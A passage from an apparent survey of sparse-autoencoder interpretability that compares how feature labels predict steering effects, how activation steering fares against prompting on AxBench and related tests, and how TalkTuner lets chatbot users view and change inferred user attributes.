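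All twelve participants had worked on language model research and knew something about SAEs, so their ratings are weak evidence of how beginners would rate the tool. None of them used Neuronpedia for comparison, and the study didn't report whether they could predict what their chosen features would do. The ratings therefore measure how much participants liked the tool, and Colin and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat liking a tool as evidence of understanding.

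*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that makes relevant features easier to find by starting from the model's mistakes. It examines models that sort texts into categories, such as news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, it collects the articles that activate it and counts the model's right and wrong answers. If a feature is active in 200 articles, and the model labeled 60 of them Business when the right answer was Sci/Tech, the feature scores 30% for that error. Ranking all 6,144 features this way puts the ones most closely tied to the error at the top, though a high score doesn't prove that a feature causes the error.

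Five PhD students who study interpretability each spent two hours on a video call with the researchers, including 30 minutes exploring the news model. They found the rankings helpful but had trouble working out what individual features meant. The tool showed only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong category in the data. If they copied a snippet into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because its value also depended on words outside the snippet. Some features had no clear meaning at all, and one participant said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The participants needed a better way to check whether they had understood a feature, which Kerrigan and colleagues list among the improvements to make.

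## When a feature's label does not predict what steering it does

One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the names of months, so a feature browser might well label it "months". When Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered with it in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, the model wrote the digits of years instead of months. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next.

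A feature's label normally describes the texts that activate it, not how moving its slider changes what the model writes next. Anthropic's tests of 29 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features showed that steering can have effects the label doesn't predict, and researchers have since worked out some of the reasons.

### Labels that depend on the choice of texts

A label can be wrong even about which inputs activate a feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the pattern in these sentences varied by dataset. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

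Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in lists of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which nobody had reason to think represented concepts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an interpretability illusion in which the sentences that most activate a direction can look alike even if the direction means nothing. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of text fills its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another. The researchers recommend testing a label on several collections. They studied BERT's neurons rather than SAE features,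 but a feature page built from a single set of passages could mislead people in the same way.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on OpenAI's prediction test. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only half of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

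They then checked whether the labelled neurons affected the model's answers. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If the neurons labelled "location" carry the location, replacing their values with those from the same prompt about Italy should change the answer to "Rome". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as rarely as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose values closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the layer contained useful neurons that choosing by label missed.

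### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles of a feature separately. They start from a list of the 20 output tokens that the feature raises most, calculated much as on a Neuronpedia page. The *input score* compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. They collect between 20 and 100 texts, take the token in each that activates the feature most, and calculate

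input score = (top-activating tokens that are in the list) / (all top-activating tokens)

The *output score* measures whether turning the feature up makes the listed tokens more likely. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", once normally and once with the feature turned up very high. Each time, the researchers find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

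P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from near zero to 0.8 and makes it the top-ranked token, the output score is about 0.8.

The table shows two features of Gemma 2 and how the model continued "She saw a".

| | "primary" feature, layer 8 | "hair" feature, layer 22 |
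|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The "primary" feature is active on the word "primary". Strong steering made the model write as if the previous word had been "primary", which makes "school" the most likely next word. The month feature behaves the same way. Both features seem to represent what the model has just read, with later layers predicting what comes next.

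Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between had low scores on both. Most features scored near zero on at least one measure. The few that scored high on both were still hard to steer with. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but turning it up produced a sentence that repeated "lenses".

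Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering. A cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of features and raised the number of listed words per generated text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random had no effect. On AxBench, a cutoff of 0.1 raised the average score of features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2. At a later layer, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470.

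The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores for SAEs, but the improvement over the researchers' own unfiltered run was about 1.9 times at the first layer and 1.2 times at the second. The filtered average also leaves out the concepts whose features failed, so it doesn't help a user who wanted one of those. The score is based on particular words, so it could miss a feature that changes something subtler, such as politeness.

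### Do clearer features steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. It compared whole SAEs rather than individual features, using 90 SAEs trained on three models with different designs and numbers of features active at once. Interpretability was scored with a test like EleutherAI's detection test, and steering with AxBench's score.

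Kendall's coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. The coefficient is roughly the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among SAEs with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most.

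Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that steer strongly. Their test ignores meaning altogether. They turn a feature up and see how much the log-probability of the single most likely next token changes, in either direction. If that probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about 1.1. Features with large changes made better sliders than those chosen by output score:

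| Model | All features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

These figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly, because the researchers tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. All of them are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Among the selected features, Kendall's coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an SAE's interpretability score is a poor basis for choosing which SAE to build sliders on. The study only compared different SAEs, though, so it can't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE makes the better slider.

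### Labels written from a feature's effects

An obvious fix is to base the label on what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One gives a language model the same kind of list of raised tokens, plus the tokens the feature lowers most. The other turns the feature up while the model reads 32 random passages and records which tokens' logits change most. Both take much less compute than searching a large corpus for texts that activate the feature.

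Each label was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the steered model generated three sets of texts, one with the feature turned up and two with random features turned up instead. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

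Labels based on the texts that activate a feature usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the feature's effects usually did better on the output test. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence were generally best on both. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and made words about war more likely. A user would need to know both facts to expect phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But even the better labels passed the output test only about two-thirds of the time for features of the residual stream, and less often for features of other parts of the model.

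The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23, the output-based label was a broader version of the input-based one, and in another 23 the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In this sample, a user who saw only the usual input-based label would often miss something about what the slider does, even though the label described the input accurately.

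Output-based labels are limited too, since they can only describe effects that show up as particular words. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues say these labels might miss features that track a token's position in the text.

Image features can be labeled without a word list by asking the model directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave models that read both pictures and text a blank white image, turned up one feature in the part that processes images, and asked what the image showed. This sometimes corrected labels written from the photographs that activated a feature most. One feature was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its photographs, but steering it produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. Birds were probably just common in those photographs. The synthetic images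 in *Distill* were meant to avoid this problem with real photos.

Blank-image steering alone did worse than photographs on most measures, and combining the two worked best. In Gemma 3, a generated picture that matched the label activated the feature more than a random photograph did 84% of the time with the combined method, 79% with photographs alone, and 68% with steering alone.

### The steering grid

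People who check a label by steering often try one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that such a test fills one cell of a larger table. The columns are different strengths, both positive and negative. The rows are what gets steered: the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount.

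They filled in the grid for three small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using introspective questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and practical tasks that should be unrelated, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Each model relied on a narrow vocabulary when answering the introspective questions, and the researchers looked for the features responsible.

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly tended to open with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times at each steering strength. The table gives the share of the 96 answers that contained a disclaimer, and two measures of whether the text had broken down. For scale, the activations had an average length of about 1,577.

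| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard detector | Intact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |

Based on its label, turning the feature up should produce more disclaimers. At +500, the model produced far fewer and instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature's behavior at ordinary values, and that the same direction has a different effect beyond that range.

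The last column weakens this example, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact. The rest mostly repeated the same phrases. A Gemma feature with a similar label is a cleaner example. Steering it to −200 cut disclaimers only from 97% to 61% of answers, but raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary was almost as varied as in unsteered text, and 89% of the answers were intact.

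#### Several sliders at once

The researchers then combined three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Turning any one of them down to −500 left the answers to practical tasks intact, but turning all three down together ruined them. A soup recipe kept its layout but was filled with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

Part of the reason is simply that three pushes add up to a bigger one. If the directions were exactly at right angles, the combined push would be √3, or about 1.73, times as long as each. These overlap slightly, which makes it 1.91 times, so three features at −500 push about as hard as one at −955. The researchers therefore compared pushes of similar size, counting how often each produced the invented codes:

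| What they steered in Qwen | Texts with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Half of the six flagged texts from random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". This kind of damage therefore seems to depend on these three features and not just on the size of the push. Random directions still reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, and the other sets of three features often caused more word-for-word repetition than the original set did.

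The same comparison on Gemma was clearer. Turning three features up together broke 58% of the practical answers, while random directions of the same size broke 2%. On Llama, when the researchers turned features down, one feature at a matched size did nearly as much damage as three, so size explained most of the difference. In all three models, however, feature directions can do more damage than random ones of the same size. This matters to anyone who offers users a panel of sliders, because checking each slider separately doesn't show what happens when a user moves several.

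#### Detectors that miss broken text

The standard detector in the table flags a text if it is very short, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times. It flagged none of the answers at +500, although nearly nine in ten were not intact. Text that repeats whole phrases passes all three checks. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a measure of variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. At +500 the variety was 46% of that in unsteered text, and at +1000 it was 16%.

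Another common check is whether the steered text is surprising to the unsteered model. This check can favor repetitive text over a real change of voice, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. When the researchers screened 50 Qwen features for changes like the switch to a philosopher's voice, their rule picked out one candidate, whose steered text turned out to be strings of repeated words separated by commas. The check had passed this text but rejected the philosopher's voice, which was nearly seven times as surprising as ordinary text.

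They don't estimate how often features change character in this way, and the evidence is limited to one clear case in Gemma and one partial case in Qwen. All three models are small, and two of the three SAEs were trained on versions of the models that hadn't yet been trained as chatbots. The labels came from the models' answers to a few dozen prompts, and a larger collection of texts might have revealed the second voice. No people rated whether the steered text was coherent.

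Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also relabelled the Qwen feature from its steered text. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, which weren't told where the samples came from, both gave the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". This describes the slider's effect better than "AI self-disclaimer", since the philosophical voice also appeared in answers about recipes and engines. The result covers only one feature, and most of the steered text used to label it was probably repetitive.

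### What an honest slider would show

A slider for the month feature could carry two descriptions, "active on months after a day" and "turning it up produces years". The second has to come from steering the model, ideally at more than one strength in each direction. A short sample of text at each setting would help users more than a phrase, because they could see, for example, a philosopher's voice appear and then become incoherent. The slider should also mark where the text starts to lose variety and show what happens to an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe.

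Combinations of features are harder to check in advance. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, so the interface would have to run its checks again whenever a user moved a second slider.

Chalnev and colleagues built something close to the first part of this. They generated 896 short texts for each feature of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with that feature turned up, ran the texts back through the SAE, and subtracted the average feature values for ordinary text:

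effect = (average feature values, steered text) − (average feature values, unsteered text)

The result is a list of the features that become more or less active in what the model writes. For the month feature, it includes "Last digit of a year" and "The number two". The researchers' interface, EffectVis, shows this list beside the texts that activate the feature. It relies on ordinary labels, but uses them to describe finished text, the use that suits them best. The list still takes some interpretation. For example, the month feature's largest effect was on a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of all tokens.

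Researchers can also use the same measurements to build better steering directions. Chalnev and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict the effects of any direction, then used it to construct directions that would raise one chosen feature and little else. They tested these on nine topics, multiplying a score for staying on topic by a score for coherence. At the best strength for each topic, the new directions averaged 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for the SAE features' own directions and 0.22 for mean differences. For London, the score rose from 0.006 to 0.54.

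The test had models without chat training continue the words "I think", so the directions may work less well in a conversation. The London slider would still need a marked range, because when it was set well above its best strength, the model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

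## AxBench: feature steering compared with prompting

Steering works better when features are chosen by their effects on the output, but someone who wants text about London can also just type "mention London". AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, compares eight ways of steering activations with prompting and three kinds of fine-tuning on the same tasks. Researchers were still using it in late 2026 to judge new steering methods.

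### How AxBench works

The test steers the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, so every concept has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that supposedly represents it. The concepts range from concrete ones, such as C and C++ syntax, to vague ones, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

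Most methods need training examples. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. This costs less than a cent per concept. The SAE features need no examples because their directions already exist.

The researchers then gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept, such as a request to explain natural selection. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the researchers put this prompt before the instruction.

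GPT-4o-mini also did the grading. It rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't do well by ignoring the concept, or by repeating it endlessly.

In one published example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the instruction was to explain natural selection. With a prompt, Gemma 2 9B compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then described birds whose beaks suit different foods. That answer was rated 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With the SAE feature turned up, the model wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the attendees, as if reviewing a conference. That answer was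 rated 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. The scores are fairly close, though only the first answer would help a student.

### Prompting first, SAE features well behind

The table gives averages over the four layers for the main methods. "Wins" is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature, counting ties as half. For detection, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

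| Method | Steering (0–2) | Wins against SAE feature | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning small edits to activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 | 89.0% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.676 | 88.8% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | 82.5% | not tested |
| Direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
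| Mean difference | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

The row for fine-tuning all the weights covers only 20 concepts per layer on the smaller model, because of its cost.

Prompting had a bigger advantage on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while SAE features stayed at about 0.16. LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, and the gap would probably be even wider on models that follow instructions better.

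The ranking for detection is different. Mean differences, probes and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first place, slightly ahead of asking GPT-4o-mini whether a text contained the concept. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which suggests that the task was easy, probably because GPT-4o-mini used telltale words whenever it wrote about a concept. SAE features still did much worse than this classifier.

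ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is especially relevant to interface design because a single direction could drive both a gauge and a slider. The direction is trained so that reading an activation along it picks out the tokens where the concept is present, and adding it makes the 72 example answers more probable. A probe is trained only to detect the concept, which is one reason its direction makes a poor slider.

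Bhalla and colleagues had already found that prompting outperformed the internal methods they tested on ten simple topics. Among those methods, lenses, which translate activations into words using the model's own output matrix, were best at inserting a topic. SAEs and probes did worse, and each method's performance varied with the feature and the model.

### Were the SAE features badly chosen?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They are wrong to say that it applied a single strength to all features, since Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength separately for every concept and method. The benchmark's use of addition instead of clamping doesn't explain SAEs' low score either, since clamping scored 0.088 in the same test, about half as much as addition.

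The complaint about labels is much stronger. Wu and colleagues concede that Neuronpedia's machine-written labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract ideas. They also tried ignoring the labels and using whichever SAE feature best separated a concept's 144 example texts. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad and colleagues got better steering by selecting features for their effect on the output.

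Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with human ones. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored how well each feature's predictions matched each tag:

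F = 2·TP / (2·TP + k·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the feature correctly matched to the tag, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of tagged posts it missed. The weight k depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, a tag on 1% of posts gives a k of about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag, and a feature catches 80 of them but also flags 10 others. It would score 0.84 with k = 1, but it scores 0.57 with k = 10. This weighting favours features that are active through much of a post about the topic over those that respond to passing mentions.

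They kept the 50 best matches after dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores. They then clamped each feature in Gemma 2 9B at 20 strengths, again choosing the best one for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning baseline, which scored roughly 0.6, more than three times what SAE features had scored on that model.

Prompting still did better than feature steering. Its scores rose too, plausibly because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a vague label. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and would probably also have risen with simpler ones, so matching it is less impressive than it sounds.

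Feature steering scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating, which measures how well the text includes the topic. It lost to prompting mainly on relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

One result conflicts with the evidence that input-based labels predict steering poorly. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter, performance barely changed, so matching features to topics by what activates them was nearly enough. The tags are common, broad topics, and the researchers kept only the best matches from a large dictionary. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball may be a safer choice for steering than one that is active on the name of a month following a day.

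### Auto Steer against a typed request

AxBench would not detect if steering made a model's answers less accurate. Its instructions tell the judge to consider only whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how informative it is, so a fluent answer full of errors can get full marks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out more broadly that the benchmark checks for off-target effects only by measuring instruction following and fluency.

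*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) instead used exam questions to test Auto Steer, the Goodfire tool that turned a typed request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. The study used 14 requests and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three for each subject, and had two Llama models reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini gave each response two scores out of 5, one for how well it showed the requested behaviour and one for coherence.

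| | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Correct, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Correct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than the prompt did, but it also greatly reduced their accuracy. The largest drop came from a request to be educational and accessible, which cut the smaller model's accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Part of the loss came from responses that were marked wrong because they never gave an answer in the required form. Requests that suit an exam, such as being concise or diplomatic, reduced accuracy less. Combining the prompt with Auto Steer had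 the strongest effect on the smaller model's behaviour, but on the larger model it had a weaker effect than Auto Steer alone.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance, but their figures support this less strongly than it seems. On the 70B model, adding the request to the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the prompt preserved accuracy partly by changing almost nothing. A firmer prompt might have made the model funny but also less accurate. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy.

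Results also depend on how features are chosen. In an earlier one-week trial with 10 behaviours and 30 prompts per behaviour, a language model picked three features from the ten that best matched a search and set their strengths. On the 70B model, its choices beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, but plain prompting still gave the best balance of the two.

### Steering that learns from prompts

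Newer methods have closed much of the gap with prompting on AxBench, and some have overtaken it. The clearest example is a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model over the same answer with and without a steering prompt in front, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to measure the prompt's effect at each token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

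They therefore made the size of the push depend on the token:

h′ = h + a · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here h is the activation, v the direction and a the overall strength. Training sets v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. A token's activation moves by 1.5a along v if w·h + b is 1.5, and doesn't change if w·h + b is −0.4.

Applied at every layer, this method scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075. The gains came from answers that contained more of the concept, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes another method that comes close to prompting on concepts from its training. It uses a second network that takes a typed steering request and the user's instruction and produces a direction to add.

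Both methods depend on written requests or on examples of text containing the concept. They could let a user adjust the strength of a request that is easy to put into words, but that isn't the same as controlling something a written request can't affect.

Prompts and steering can also work together, despite the poor results with Auto Steer. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as dividing a reply into sections. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them with prompting alone and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Combining prompting with their steering at one layer raised this to 93.1%, and coherence barely changed (94.6 against 94.8 out of 100). Phi-3 Mini improved from 72.5% to 89.8%, with a small loss of coherence.

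### Where steering beats a prompt

If prompting won only because developers train models to follow instructions, it should win on any quality that a user can name. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that it doesn't. Their method cleans up the mean difference, which picks up anything that happens to distinguish the examples, such as their topic or length:

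v = P · (m − M)

Here m is the average activation for the target concept, and M is the average of all the concepts' means. P keeps only the part of the difference between m and M that lies along directions in which the target's examples vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little. In a test that drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic, the uncleaned direction lost 46% of its AxBench score, and the cleaned one lost 12%.

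They compared steering and prompting on AxBench and on three other tests, which cover truthful answers, personality traits and emotions. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where the last three columns run from 0 to 100:

| | AxBench (0–2) | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
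| Cleaned direction | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting was still best at inserting topics, but the cleaned direction did best on the other three tests on all three models tested. On personality and emotion, the plain mean difference beat the prompt only on Gemma. Gemma did worse on the truthfulness test with the prompt than with no steering.

This comparison may be unfair to prompting, whereas AxBench may be unfair to steering. The researchers used one short, untuned instruction as the prompt, such as a request to focus on incorporating the concept throughout, but tuned the strength and other settings of the steering methods for each concept. Such an instruction suits a topic better than a mood, so a careful description of an anxious narrator might do much better than asking a model to incorporate anxiety.

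Steering may have a more lasting advantage in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71% as the model drifted away from its instructions. With the cleaned direction, it fell from 93% to 80%. With the mean difference, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. Five concepts are too few to settle the matter, but steering is appealing when an instruction is far back in the conversation because it applies at every token.

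### What the scores leave out

Most of these figures depend on a language model's judgement. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model. The human ratings ranked these five conditions in the same order as the automatic judge's, though the judge was stricter about fluency. The study didn't include prompting, so it didn't check the judge's comparison between steering and prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students and found no clear bias towards one method, but they also found texts that plainly matched a topic and still got a concept rating of 0.

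The choice of concepts also limits the results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts come from SAE features, are often very narrow, and aren't organized by subject. For example, few users would ask for an answer that includes references to rental equipment.

AxBench also tests whether a method can insert a concept, but not whether it can finely adjust one, which is the main thing a slider is supposed to offer. The judge is instructed to give a 1 when the concept is present only minimally or awkwardly and a 2 when the answer incorporates it more fully. If a user wanted a single light touch of humour in a serious letter, a method that provided it would score lower than one that added more.

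The prompts in AxBench came from GPT-4o-mini, and an inexperienced user might write worse ones. This probably matters little for simple topics. Xenos and colleagues scored 1.03 on Gemma 2 9B with a one-line instruction, close to the 1.07 that Wu and colleagues got with generated prompts, although the judge and concepts differed. Prompt quality could matter more for qualities that people recognize when they read them but can't easily describe.

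Finally, software chose the steering strength in these tests by trying each option and keeping the one that the judge scored highest. A person using a slider would try a few settings, read some replies and stop. They might settle on a worse setting than the software found, or on one they prefer even though the judge would score it lower.

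## Three user studies of chatbots with internal controls

Three research projects have given chatbot users controls over the model's internals. TalkTuner shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them change it. Steerable Chatbots adds a setting for preferences such as budget or luxury, and DimSteer makes new sliders for each piece of writing. Unlike ConceptViz and SAEfarer, which were built for people who study language models, these three don't require users to know what an activation is.

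### TalkTuner: what the chatbot has inferred about the user

The best answer to "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" depends on who is asking, and a chatbot may infer this from hints in the conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, for a "user model" covering the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

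Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes, such as age and gender, were known, and little such data existed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat therefore wrote 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an invented user with one assigned attribute, such as being male. Each probe took activations of 5,120 numbers as input and learned to tell one category, such as "adolescent", from the others.

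Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes that differ only in which token's activation they use. For the *reading probes*, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and used the activation at the final token, where the model is about to name an age. For the *control probes*, they used the activation at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer the request. To steer the model, they added a probe's direction at a strength of 8 in each of layers 20 to 29.

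They tested control with 30 questions per attribute. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values such as female and male, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its value. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Detection with control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
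| Steering with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that were slightly better at detecting an attribute were slightly worse at steering it, so TalkTuner uses different directions for its gauge and its control. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on activations in which the model was preparing for many different tasks. The gaps are small. For gender, the difference between 80% and 93% is four correct answers out of 30 (24 versus 28).

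AxBench found that probes steer badly, but this test was much easier to pass. GPT-4 compared answers from two opposite extremes and didn't grade whether they were fluent or true. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot once said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. GPT-4 could match that answer to a poorer user, even though it would leave a traveller worse off.

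The finished dashboard sits beside the chat. Every attribute starts as "unknown" and then shows the most likely category with a percentage. The user can pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

#### What 19 people found

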